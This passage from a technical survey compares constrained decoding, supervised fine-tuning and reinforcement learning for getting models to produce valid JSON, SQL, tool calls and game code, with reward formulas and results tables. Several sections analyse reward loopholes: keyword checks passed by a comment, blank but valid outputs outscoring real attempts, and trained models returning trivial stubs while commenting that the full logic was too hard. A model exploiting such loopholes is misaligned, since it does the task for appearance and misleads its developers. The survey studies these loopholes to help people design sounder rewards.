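The mask also doesn't account for the length limit. As Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) define it in *GrammarRL*, the mask checks only that some valid ending exists, even if that ending needs more tokens than the model has left. A model writing a long page into a string field can therefore reach the limit with the string still open, and the result does not parse.

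Engines also differ in how much of a schema they enforce. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected almost 10,000 schemas from real software and ran several engines with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the percentage of schemas for which the model produced a valid output.

| Engine | Function calls | Easier GitHub schemas | Harder GitHub schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
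| None | 90 | 65 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 86 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 75 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 79 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 59 | 3 |

Outlines did worse than no engine on the GitHub schemas, mainly because it timed out. OpenAI's own service accepted only 9% of the harder schemas, but its output complied with essentially all of those. Some open engines accepted more schemas but did not always enforce them. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 of 45 categories, whereas Guidance did so in one category but failed to compile some schemas in 25. These versions date from early 2025, so the ranking is probably out of date. But a developer still has to run an ordinary validator on the output, because an engine can accept a schema and enforce only part of it.

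Speed is less of an obstacle to constrained decoding than it was. In Geng and colleagues' tests on function calls, the median time per token was 15 milliseconds without constrained decoding and 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines. Guidance took 6 milliseconds, because it skips the model's computation wherever the grammar allows only one continuation.

Compiling was a bigger problem for software agents because they may offer the model a different set of tools with each request. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cut compilation time from more than 1,000 milliseconds to about 10, partly by reusing pieces that different grammars share and postponing work until the parser needs it. Total response time stayed within 6% of unconstrained generation.

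They also measured how often models made the correct tool call, with and without the mask. With the mask, every call fitted its schema.

| Model | Valid, no mask | Correct, no mask | Correct, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.1% | 6.1% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7% | 33.1% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 59.5% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.9% | 45.6% | 86.4% |

If masking left the already valid calls unchanged, about 85% of the calls it repaired for the 70B model were correct, compared with about a third for the 1B model. The large model's invalid calls were mostly the right calls in the wrong format, so masking recovered those 41 points without RL.

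*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a 2B model gained more from a well-matched constraint than a 32B model did. On these tool calls, however, the 70B model gained almost twice as much as the 8B model. The gain seems to depend more on how badly a model handles the particular format than on its size.

### How a mask can mislead the model

At each token, the engine checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to reach one. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the problem with strings of five binary digits. The grammar requires a string that starts with 0 to continue with only 0s, so the 17 valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. A model that assigns equal probability to all strings should produce each valid one with probability 1/17. Under the mask, it picks 0 as the first digit half the time, and the remaining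 digits must then be 0, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

For two valid outputs $s$ and $s'$, *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the distortion as

$$\frac{P_{\text{mask}}(s)}{P_{\text{mask}}(s')} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \cdot \frac{\prod_t Z_t(s')}{\prod_t Z_t(s)}.$$

The mask therefore favours outputs that pass through points where the model gave high probability to forbidden tokens. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that, to remove this bias, an engine would have to weight each token by the model's chance of completing a valid output after it, which usually takes too much computation. Sampling without a mask and discarding invalid outputs gives the right proportions, but it takes about two tries per valid output in the binary example and would take more than nine in the quiz example.

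Tuccio and colleagues illustrate the same problem with words. A model would otherwise call something a "great" or "huge" success, but the grammar forbids both adjectives. It picks "real" from the unlikely words that remain, and the most likely permitted continuation is then "disaster".

Forcing a model to write format tokens can also cause problems. If it would otherwise begin "The answer is 14", making it open a brace and write a field name puts it in a context to which it assigned low probability. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives a small example in which the feasible mass, the total probability the model assigns to tokens the format allows, is near zero for the first tokens and below 0.53 throughout.

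Even so, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct output. Under the mask, that probability is the original one divided by the product of the feasible masses at each step, and no feasible mass exceeds 1. In the quiz, it rises from 0.0648 to 0.0648/0.108 = 0.60. The binary example is consistent with this, because if the correct string is 10110, its probability is 1/32 with or without the mask. There, the mask shifts the probability of invalid strings onto a valid but wrong one, so it does no better than unconstrained sampling and worse than discarding invalid strings and retrying.

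The proof assumes that the grammar admits the correct answer and that the prompt, the required format and any prior reasoning stay the same. It also counts a right answer in the wrong format as a failure. Much of the disagreement about masking is about this last assumption. At the second position in the quiz, the unmasked model puts 84% of its probability on Jupiter in one form or another, while the masked model outputs Jupiter 60% of the time. Masking therefore lowers accuracy for a reader who accepts any form of the answer, but raises it for a program that needs a number.

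Nguyen and colleagues tested the claim on open models, including with a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned in ordinary prose and a second model extracted the answer, accuracy was 86.8% without a mask on the extraction and 89.9% with one. When Qwen had to reason inside a JSON field, masked accuracy averaged only 77%, with a standard deviation of 27 points across prompts. The researchers attribute this to the request to reason in JSON, not to the mask. Most of the benefit of masking came from adding constraints on the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters, which raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. Geng and colleagues also found no loss from masking on three reasoning tasks, and small gains with most engines.

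Both studies used very simple schemas. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested harder ones and found signs that the mask can reduce accuracy. It asked models to extract information from images into JSON, once through the providers' structured-output services and once with an ordinary prompt. All six models from OpenAI and Google filled in fewer fields correctly through the services. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored 71.8% through the service and 76.2% with the ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompt contained detailed rules for missing values, so a difference in instructions could explain part of the gap. But a developer with a strong model and a complicated schema should test both methods before assuming that the mask doesn't reduce accuracy.

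### Good examples against RL

The other argument is that models learn quality better from examples than from rewards. Feng and colleagues at Apple provide the most direct evidence. Their benchmark pairs nearly 1,800 images (screenshots, photographs, documents and charts) with schemas, some deeply nested. They also built a training set with frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used it to train an internal 3-billion-parameter model.

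For RL, they compared each output $O$ with the reference answer $G$:

$$R(O,G) = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{if } O \text{ is not valid JSON,} \\ \alpha \cdot \text{FMA}(O,G)^2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

FMA, or field match accuracy, is the share of the reference's fields that the output gets right. The multiplier $\alpha$ is 1 if the output fits the schema and 0.8 if it does not. Because FMA is squared, the same improvement adds more to the reward when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 60% of fields adds 0.11, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The penalty for breaking the schema is relatively small. An output that breaks the schema but gets 90% of its fields right has a reward of 0.648, slightly more than the 0.64 for an output that fits the schema and gets 80% right.

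The model produced 32 outputs per prompt, and the trainer compared each with the average of the others. The RL runs used 14,000 examples. One run started from the baseline model and another from a model that had already gone through SFT on 50,000 different examples. For comparison, Feng and colleagues ran SFT on the same 14,000 examples.

| Training | Fits the schema | Fields correct | Whole answer correct |
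|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.7% | 45.6% | 4.4% |
| RL (14,000) | 72.0% | 47.1% | 4.9% |
| SFT (14,000) | 81.3% | 54.9% | 6.5% |
| SFT (50,000) | 85.8% | 56.5% | 7.1% |
| SFT (50,000), then RL | 86.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |

On the same data, SFT improved field accuracy by 9.3 points and RL by 1.5. RL after SFT raised schema compliance by 0.8 points, or about 14 more valid outputs in the whole test, which could easily be noise. RL alone mostly improved schema compliance, which a mask might have done without training. The comparison has no masked baseline, whereas Rombach and colleagues' study of process models includes a grammar condition.

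Feng and colleagues conjecture that a 3B model's ability is capped, so it learns less from its own samples than from frontier models' outputs. This is plausible because if none of the 32 samples reads a dense chart correctly, RL can only favour the least bad misreading, while SFT trains the model on the right values. RL also used the same reference answers, but only to compute a single score per output.

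Other explanations are possible. The frontier models that wrote the training examples also drafted the benchmark's answers through the same procedure, so SFT may have taught the model their habits as well as better extraction. The experiments also covered only one reward and one model size. If the conjecture is right, RL's disadvantage should shrink with a larger model that sometimes gets the whole answer right, but nobody has yet tested this on the benchmark.

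The examples also have to be varied. A model that Feng and colleagues trained only on invented schemas did much worse on real ones. Another, trained only on screenshots with shallow schemas, often extracted the right values from charts but flattened the nested structure that the schema required.

In *FMBench*, Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) found a similar pattern for documents in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and tables. They trained four models on 800 examples. SFT made the content more similar to the reference in every model, while GRPO without SFT changed the similarity score by at most 0.0014 out of a maximum of 1. Adding GRPO after SFT lowered the score in three of the four models. This is weak evidence against RL, however, because the reward for structure compared summaries of the output and the reference, and a summary can hardly show whether a table is broken.

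### The reply from RL's defenders

RL's defenders object that SFT ties a model to its examples word for word. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) tested this by using the same human-written answers for both methods. SFT trained the model to copy them, while RL had it write its own answers and rewarded those closer in meaning to the human ones, as measured by a separate model that turns texts into vectors. With Qwen 7B, the RL version won 26.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, and the SFT version won 21.0%. SFT followed by RL won 30.7%.

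This is the opposite of Feng and colleagues' result, and the tasks may explain why. A request for advice has many good answers, so copying one of them exactly wastes effort, whereas an invoice has only one correct total. Structured extraction looks more like the invoice, and designing a web page looks more like the request for advice. Even within the RLSR experiments, SFT did better than RL on short Python functions for all three base models when the examples came from TULU, one of the two datasets.

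The defenders also object that a grammar cannot capture most of what makes an output good. Markdown can be valid and still have headings at inconsistent levels. A quiz page can be grammatical even if its "Next" button lies underneath a picture, because that fault appears only when a browser draws the page. A mask therefore solves the smaller part of the problem for interactive pages.

A developer can use any scorer without RL by running it on a large batch of outputs, keeping the best ones and using them for SFT. Samaraweera and colleagues did this, keeping only programs that passed every test. Unlike RL, this approach doesn't use failures, so a page with a dead button is left out of the training data instead of being made less likely. RL also draws new samples as the model improves, although a developer can imitate this by repeating the selection several times.

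### Using both

Applying a mask while the model generates its RL training samples makes every sample valid, so the reward can mainly measure content. This should help most when the model rarely produces the format without the mask.

Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes this way, using LoRA. The tasks were translating English into written labels for signs, classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. For each input, the model produced three masked samples, and a search for high-probability outputs added a fourth. A frozen copy of the model scored each output by how likely it was given the input and how well the input could be guessed from it, so the method needed no example answers. Task scores rose by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained model under the same mask, with gains from 1.0 to 22.8 across tasks and sizes. Each configuration was trained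 only once.

The combination did not always beat simpler methods. For name-finding with the 8B model, training raised the score from 75.2 to 78.7, but the untrained model reached 85.7 with beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs at once and takes about three times as much computation per answer. With only the second half of the reward, the score fell to 59.7, because RL still depends on a sound measure of quality even when a mask guarantees that the samples are valid.

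Tuccio and colleagues calculate the training update from the model's unmasked probabilities, because masking hides how unlikely a sequence was. Their method still does little to teach the opening of the format. Its advantages add up to zero within each group, so a token that the mask forces at the start of every sample gets no net update from the reward. The model will probably still need the mask when it is deployed, and a new grammar requires another round of training. A short SFT stage on the format beforehand would address the problem with the opening, because the mask has less to correct when the model already tends to start with the right brace and field name.

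## Scoring validity and execution

When a developer runs RL without a mask, some sampled outputs fail to parse, and others parse but do nothing useful. The reward function must score both kinds, and the difference between the two scores determines how strongly training favours validity for its own sake.

Database queries were an early case. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a model to translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. SFT suits part of this task badly because it penalizes a query that lists the right conditions in a different order from the example, even though the order is irrelevant. *Seq2SQL* therefore ran each query on the database and based the reward on the outcome. An invalid query received the lowest reward, a valid query with a wrong result received a higher one, and a query with the correct result received the highest.

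*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used four reward levels for general programs: compile error, runtime error, failed tests, and all tests passed. A program that fails one test out of ten gets the same reward as one that fails all ten. Samaraweera and colleagues used a reward for Julia and Ballerina that depends mostly on the share of tests passed, so the first program would score higher.

Seq2SQL returned the correct result for 59.4% of questions, compared with 35.9% for an earlier system. But Seq2SQL also used the fixed structure of SQL to rule out many malformed queries, so RL was not the only difference. According to *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021), later work found that RL added little here because the model didn't need to write the conditions as an ordered sequence.

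### Bonus, penalty, gate and graded score

Let $v$ be 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. Let $q$ be the output's usefulness from 0 to 1, such as the share of quiz questions that work. An invalid quiz page cannot run, so its $q$ is 0. The weight $b$ sets how much validity counts.

- A bonus adds points for validity: $r = q + bv$.
- A penalty subtracts points for invalidity: $r = q - b(1-v)$.
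- A gate withholds the other rewards from an invalid output: $r = vq$.
- A graded score gives some of the validity points for partial success: $r = q + bs$, where $s$ is the share of the output that is sound.

The table shows the rewards for a group of four quiz pages with $b = 0.5$. The last two rows give the GRPO advantage of the blank page, first in this group and then in a group where the other three pages break off.

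| Quiz page | Bonus | Penalty | Gate | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks off after 60% of the text | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Valid but blank | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Valid, half the questions work | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Valid, everything works | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| *Advantage of the blank page in this group* | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.78 | −0.60 |
| *Advantage of the blank page beside three broken pages* | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

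In GRPO, a bonus of 0.5 for valid pages and a penalty of 0.5 for invalid ones give identical advantages, because the rewards differ by 0.5 for every page and GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Only the size of the gap between valid and invalid outputs matters. Rombach and colleagues varied this gap by scoring invalid process models as −1 or 0.

Under the gate, a blank page scores no higher than a broken one, which removes the incentive to produce blank pages. However, a model that has never made a useful page learns nothing about the format. A gate matters most when a scorer could otherwise give content points to broken output, for example by comparing the words in a malformed JSON object with those in a reference.

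A model can also face a choice between safe and ambitious outputs. Suppose it can always produce a valid blank page, or it can attempt a full quiz that loads and works with probability $p$ and otherwise breaks. With a bonus or penalty, the blank page earns more on average unless

$$p > \frac{b}{1+b}.$$

The full quiz is the better choice only if it works more than a third of the time for $b = 0.5$, or more than two thirds of the time for $b = 2$. With a gate, it is the better choice if it has any chance of working. The graded score falls in between. If failed attempts break off after 60% of the text, the threshold for $b = 0.5$ drops from 33% to 17%, because a failed attempt still earns some of the validity points.

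### JSON: paying for near misses

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, tested a graded score on difficult schemas. They collected more than 108,000 schema files from the web and kept about 40,000 for a benchmark, SchemaBench. Its tasks are to generate an object that fits a long schema, fields that follow a rule written in plain language, and strings full of characters that need escaping. They wanted to use SFT but could not obtain enough valid examples for complex schemas, so they turned to RL, where a validator can score outputs without examples.

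The validator returns the share of output tokens that are correct. If the text does not parse, the validator splits it at the error and checks the rest. A separate, learned reward model adds a score. The table gives the percentage of fully correct outputs.

| Model | Released | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5 | 56.5 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 60.6 | 79.7 |

GPT-4o scored 61.1%. The graded validator accounted for only part of the improvement. In a shorter test on the 3B model, RL reached 31.2% with a pass-or-fail validator and 35.6% with the graded one. It reached 44.9% with the pass-or-fail validator when the model was allowed to write comments about the structure inside the JSON.

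Rewarding the share of correct tokens gives the model a training signal even when every output fails, but it barely distinguishes a near miss from a success. If one output is perfect and three others each have one bad token in a hundred, the rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. Lu and colleagues compute each output's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the others, so the validator contributes only +0.01 to the perfect output's advantage. A pass-or-fail score would contribute +1. GRPO would give +1.5 under either score, because it divides by the standard deviation.

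Valid but useless output is hardly a problem when the task is to produce any object that fits a schema, but it is a problem when the object has to contain an answer. The researchers also gave the models four standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, with answers in JSON. RL with a reward for fitting schemas more than doubled the 8B model's schema score, but it changed the model's scores on these tests by −5.0, +2.4, −1.1 and −0.2 points, which is no improvement overall.

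*RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) used a bonus for each of several properties. Its main task was writing recipes as JSON with fields for ingredients, steps and nutrition.

| Term | What earns it | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The JSON parser accepts the output | 1.0 |
| Structure | Every required field name appears | 1.0 |
| Format | The output has a code block and the label "json" | 0.4 |
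| Correctness | The content's words overlap with the reference | 0.5 |
| Length | A deduction of 0.01 for output that is too short or too long | 0 |

The maximum reward is 2.9. A valid JSON object with every field name but no recipe earns about 2.4, or 83% of the maximum, while a perfect recipe with one missing bracket earns at most 1.9. That ranking is defensible if the program reading the output cannot handle broken JSON, but it makes a perfect recipe worth only about 0.5 more than an empty one, half the reward for producing JSON that parses.

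After RL, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 89.7% structural accuracy and 92.1% validity, compared with 65.4% and 72.1% after SFT. Removing the validity term from the reward lowered validity to 68.3%. Removing the structure term left validity at 90.5% but lowered structural accuracy to 45.6%, because the model omitted required fields. Content accuracy stayed between 83% and 85% in every version. The model therefore learned roughly what each term measured. A mask scored higher, with 100% validity and 99.8% structural accuracy, but ran at about a sixth of the speed.

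These figures are averages over three runs, but they should be treated with caution because the paper contains several errors. It wrongly expands GRPO as "Gradient Regularized Policy Optimization", gives a maximum reward (3.2) that does not match its own weights, and lists the lack of a PPO baseline with LoRA as a limitation even though it reports one. Its structural accuracy metric also cannot require valid JSON, since the version without the validity term scored higher on structure than on validity.

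*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) combines a bonus, penalties and graded scores. Its models solve arithmetic problems by writing a JSON list of calculation steps, called a graph, which a program then executes. A valid graph earns +2 and an invalid one −2. The right answer adds 3, an answer within 10% adds 1, an answer within 20% adds 0.5, and any other wrong answer subtracts 0.5. The graph also earns one point for every value it shares with a reference solution. An invalid graph loses another two points on the answer score and two on the shared-value score.

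An invalid graph therefore scores −6, and a valid graph with a wrong answer and nothing in common with the reference scores +1.5. Making a graph valid adds 7.5 points, while making its answer correct adds only 3.5, before counting shared values. Shared values can make a wrong graph score higher than a correct one. In a problem with three given quantities and seven calculation steps, a graph that copies the reference until a mistake in the last step shares nine values and scores 10.5. A correct graph that takes a different route may share only the three given quantities and the final answer, and score 9.

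In a test with Qwen3-4B, removing the reward for shared values changed accuracy from 43.9% to 44.0%. Removing the validity reward lowered it to 42.5%, and removing the reward for correct answers lowered it to 42.8%. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so these differences are weak evidence of each reward's effect. Larger differences were unlikely, because RL had raised this model's accuracy by only about one point over SFT on that benchmark.

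### Queries: the right rows for the wrong reason

For queries, the usual test of correctness is execution matching. The scorer runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. This accepts any correct way of writing the query, but it also accepts some incorrect ones. Suppose a school stores its quiz results in a small table called `results`:

| name | class | score |
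|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7A | 5 |
| Ben | 7A | 3 |
| Cleo | 7B | 5 |
| Dev | 7B | 2 |

A teacher asks which pupils answered all five questions correctly. The reference query is `SELECT name FROM results WHERE score = 5`, but the model writes `SELECT name FROM results WHERE score > 3`. Both queries return Ana and Cleo because no pupil in the database scored 4, so the wrong query earns the full reward and RL makes the mistake more likely.

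Small tables and simple questions make it more likely that a wrong query will return the correct result by accident. Questions whose correct result is empty are the worst case, because every query that returns nothing will match. A scorer can reduce the problem by running the generated and reference queries on several databases with different contents. If each database has an independent 50% chance of exposing a particular fault, five databases will all fail to expose it about 3% of the time.

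Execution matching can also reject correct queries. If the scorer compares rows in order, it marks a correct list of names as wrong when the database returns the names in a different order from the reference. It should compare order only when the question specifies an order.

Seq2SQL (Zhong et al.) generated queries that returned the correct result for 59.4% of questions but matched the form of the reference query for only 48.3%. The 11.1-point difference includes harmless variations, such as conditions in a different order, and any wrong queries that happened to return the correct result. The two totals don't show how much of the difference comes from each.

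### Tool calls: all or nothing

A tool call names a function and supplies its arguments, so a scorer can compare it directly with a reference call. *From Failure to Mastery* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest form of this comparison. The reward is 1 if the output follows the required template, parses, and matches the reference call exactly, and 0 otherwise. When the right response is ordinary text, the model earns 1 only if it makes no call, which discourages unnecessary calls.

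Under this reward, valid but useless output would score 0, including the three-hour entry for a 30-minute meeting in Ray's calendar example. Partial credit like *ToolRL*'s (2025) would give the same call a high score. If the reward weighted function name, argument names and values equally, the call would earn 0.89, because the function, the argument names and two of the three values (the title and the date) are correct. The user would still get a three-hour meeting. Squaring the score, as Feng and colleagues did for JSON fields, would lower it only to 0.79.

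All-or-nothing scoring requires a model that already makes some correct calls. Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 27,000 synthetic conversations, split into single responses, with a group of 16 samples for each response. Before this training, the released model scored 82.1% on single requests and 22.1% on longer conversations on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. If its success rate on every training task were close to either of these scores, more than 95% of groups would contain both a success and a failure. At a success rate of 1%, only 15% would, and partial credit could help much more.

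RL raised the overall score from 62.1% to 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for SFT on the same data. Hao and colleagues did not test partial credit, so their result shows that a strict reward can work for a capable model, but not that it works better than a lenient one.

### Game code: one level at a time

A program for a board or card game can run perfectly and play the wrong game. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, built a reward that checks for this in four tiers. The model receives a description of a game and writes Python functions that list the legal moves, apply a move, and report the score. The scorer then works through the tiers:

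1. **Static checks** (weight 0.15). The code has to load and contain the required functions, and they have to return the right types of data.
2. **Random play** (0.25). The scorer plays 20 games with random moves. It checks that the program does not crash, that the same move from the same position always has the same result, that a move leaves the record of the old position unchanged, and that a finished game offers no more moves.
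3. **Scenarios** (0.30). The scorer replays about five short games that a stronger model derived from the rules, and compares the outcomes. In a version of tic-tac-toe that requires four in a row, for instance, three in a row must not end the game.
4. **Hidden information** (0.30). In a card game, the program has to take what one player has seen and invent a full sequence of events that could have led to it. The scorer replays this sequence and checks that the player would have seen the same things.

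A program that fails the static gate gets only its static points. If a program passes the gate but scores below 0.5 in random play, the scorer does not evaluate it on scenarios or hidden information. Otherwise, the scorer evaluates both, so a program can earn points for hidden information while failing every scenario.

For games without hidden information, the scorer drops the last tier and rescales the other weights to sum to 1. A program that runs smoothly but follows none of the rules in the scenarios then earns 0.57, compared with 0.40 for card games. The gates keep broken programs from earning points for rules, but in games without hidden information, a program that stays at the second tier can still earn more than half of the available reward.

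The results suggest that this happened to some extent. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 23 games and tested it on seven others, with 25 programs per game. The table gives the average percentage of checks passed.

| Tier | Released model | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 77.5 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 98.4 |
| Random play | 70.2 | 74.3 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 84.6 |
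| Scenarios | 8.5 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.4 | 33.8 |
| Hidden information | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 14.0 |

RL alone improved the static score by 5.8 points but did not improve the scenario score. RL after SFT raised the scenario score to 14.4%, so the higher tier provided a useful signal once the model could reach it often enough. These results come from one trained model per method, so another training run might change differences of this size.

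They also trained a version without the scenario reward, and tested both versions with only five programs per game. The paper's summary reports that the share of scenarios passed fell from 13.0% to 3.3% without the reward, but its per-game results average 10.6%. If the per-game results are right, the scenarios contributed little, although they were the only part of the score that tested each game's specific rules.

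The hidden-information tier shows how hard it is to define a useless answer. The model often wrote a stub for the required function, a placeholder that returns an empty list, so Serapio and colleagues gave stubs no points in that tier. The trained models still often returned something trivial, such as the last move in the game, sometimes with a comment that the full logic was too difficult. The tier also doesn't test whether the program leaks hidden information. A poker program that shows each player the opponent's cards could pass, because the invented history only has to reproduce what the player saw.

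### Keywords as a shortcut

*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza et al., 2026) rewarded some programs for containing particular words. The task was to write a solver for a selection problem in which each item has a value and pairs of items can add to or reduce the total. The selection must also meet strict constraints, because some items require others and some exclude each other. A simple program that sorts the items by value and takes the best ones often does badly because it ignores the pairs.

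The total reward is

$$r = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{exec}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{value}}.$$

$R_{\text{value}}$ measures the quality of the selection from 0 to 1, and is 0 if the selection breaks any constraint. $R_{\text{exec}}$ includes 0.1 if the code runs, 0.1 if its output has the required field, and 0.3 if the selection satisfies every constraint. If the selection breaks constraints, the scorer instead subtracts 0.03 per violation, up to a total of 0.2. $R_{\text{exec}}$ also includes 0.2 if the code contains any of 14 words, among them "graph", "edge", "neighbor", "interactions" and "backtrack". The scorer subtracts 0.2 if the code contains "sorted" and "weight" but not "interactions".

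The keyword check searches the program's text, so a comment is enough to pass it. A program that runs but breaks one constraint earns 0.134 in total without a keyword and 0.174 with the word "graph" in a comment. A sorting program can avoid the deduction by including the word "interactions" anywhere. In the game-code reward, by contrast, comments earn nothing, and code must survive random play to earn the points for it.

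Two features of the reward limited the damage. The keyword bonus was at most 0.04 of the total reward, and it fell to 0.008 after the first 40% of training. A worthless selection that satisfied every constraint received at most 0.24, while one with a quality of 0.8 could receive up to 0.80, so the largest available reward always came from the gated value of a working solution.

The trained model, which started from a released 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without additional SFT, produced selections that satisfied every constraint in 97.8% of test cases. Without the keyword terms, the figure was 74.8% and varied widely across three runs. Massoudi and colleagues conclude that the deduction for lazy sorting was essential because it pushed the model away from its easiest habit. They may be right, but most changes to this setup caused a large drop. A different way of scaling the value lowered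 the figure to 70.4%, and a reward for diversity lowered it to 61.3%. The drop from removing the keyword terms is therefore weak evidence about why those terms helped.

### When partial credit helps

Partial credit failed most clearly in the same study, when Massoudi and colleagues replaced the gate with a softer rule that subtracted a fixed amount from the value for each violated constraint. The share of selections that satisfied every constraint fell from 97.8% to 57.4% on average over three runs. In contrast, Lu and colleagues' graded validator did somewhat better than pass-or-fail scoring.

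One likely reason is that breaking a constraint can increase the value of a selection. Suppose each violation lowers the score by 0.1. A selection that includes valuable items without the items they require might have a value of 0.9 and two violations, for a score of 0.7, while a selection that follows the rules might have a value of 0.6. The illegal selection scores higher under the soft rule but gets zero under the gate. JSON has no such trade-off, because closing a bracket does not make the content worse. A model that collects more partial credit for syntax therefore also gets closer to a usable object.

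The gate also worked because the model could already satisfy it. Early in training, about 23 of every 64 sampled programs produced selections that met all the constraints, and over the whole run 86% of groups contained at least one such program. If almost every program had failed, the gate would have set nearly all the value rewards to zero, and training would have needed some graded credit to get started.

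A developer can use the break-even formula to choose the size of that credit. If an ambitious output succeeds with probability $p$, the safe, useless output earns more on average once the validity bonus $b$ exceeds $p/(1-p)$. With a reward of 1 for a working quiz, the limit is about 0.43 for a model whose full quiz pages work 30% of the time, and about 0.05 for one whose pages work 5% of the time. Weak models need partial credit most, but a smaller bonus is enough to steer them toward safe, useless outputs. A small bonus still works in GRPO when every page in a group is useless, because the only valid page in a group of four gets an advantage of +1.5 whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.05.

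## Combining several rewards

A tool call must follow the required format and name the right function with the right arguments. Developers usually score these requirements separately and add up the scores, and GRPO then compares the totals within a group. In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that adding the scores first loses information, so they normalise each reward before adding the results.

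### What a total hides

Suppose a model writes two calls for the same request, and each can earn one point for format and one for correctness. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. Training therefore reinforces a call that meets both requirements no more strongly than a call that meets only one.

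GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) replaces this calculation with three steps. Let $r_i^{(k)}$ be the $k$-th reward for output $i$, and $w_k$ the weight of that reward.

1. Normalise each reward within its group: $A_i^{(k)} = \dfrac{r_i^{(k)} - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}(r^{(k)})}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{group}}(r^{(k)})}$.
2. Add the results with their weights: $S_i = \sum_k w_k A_i^{(k)}$.
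3. Normalise the sums over the whole batch: $\hat{A}_i = \dfrac{S_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

When the totals are 0 and 2, each reward contributes −0.71 and +0.71, so the sums are −1.41 and +1.41. When the totals are 0 and 1, the outputs differ on only one reward and the other contributes nothing, so the sums are −0.71 and +0.71. The batch step divides every sum by the same number, so the first pair's advantages remain twice as large as the second's. The step is meant to stop advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards, and without it some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

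A weighted sum of rewards also hides which requirements an output met. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that GRPO gives two outputs in the same group the same advantage whenever their weighted sums are equal. The table shows this for four tool calls, with all rewards weighted equally.

| Tool call | Format | Correct | GRPO advantage | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
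| A: good format, wrong call | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| B: bad format, right call | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.63 |
| C: good format, right call | 1 | 1 | +1.50 | +1.37 |
| D: good format, wrong call | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.37 |

GDPO separates A from B, but it ranks the right call last. One output failed on format and two failed on correctness, so format has the smaller standard deviation, and dividing by it makes the format failure count for more. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that, on each prompt, GDPO in effect multiplies a reward by its weight divided by its standard deviation in that group. With equal weights and a group of 16, a pass-or-fail reward that one output fails therefore counts about twice as much as one that half the outputs fail.

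A simpler change is to keep GRPO's total and drop the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1, which fixes the first problem. The second problem remains, because calls A and B still have the same total and would both get −0.25.

### Tool calls and code

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on the training task from ToolRL, which has 4,000 examples of requests with reference tool calls. The format reward is 1 if the model's reasoning, tool call and reply appear between the right tags in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3:

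$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{M}{M_{\max}} - 3.$$

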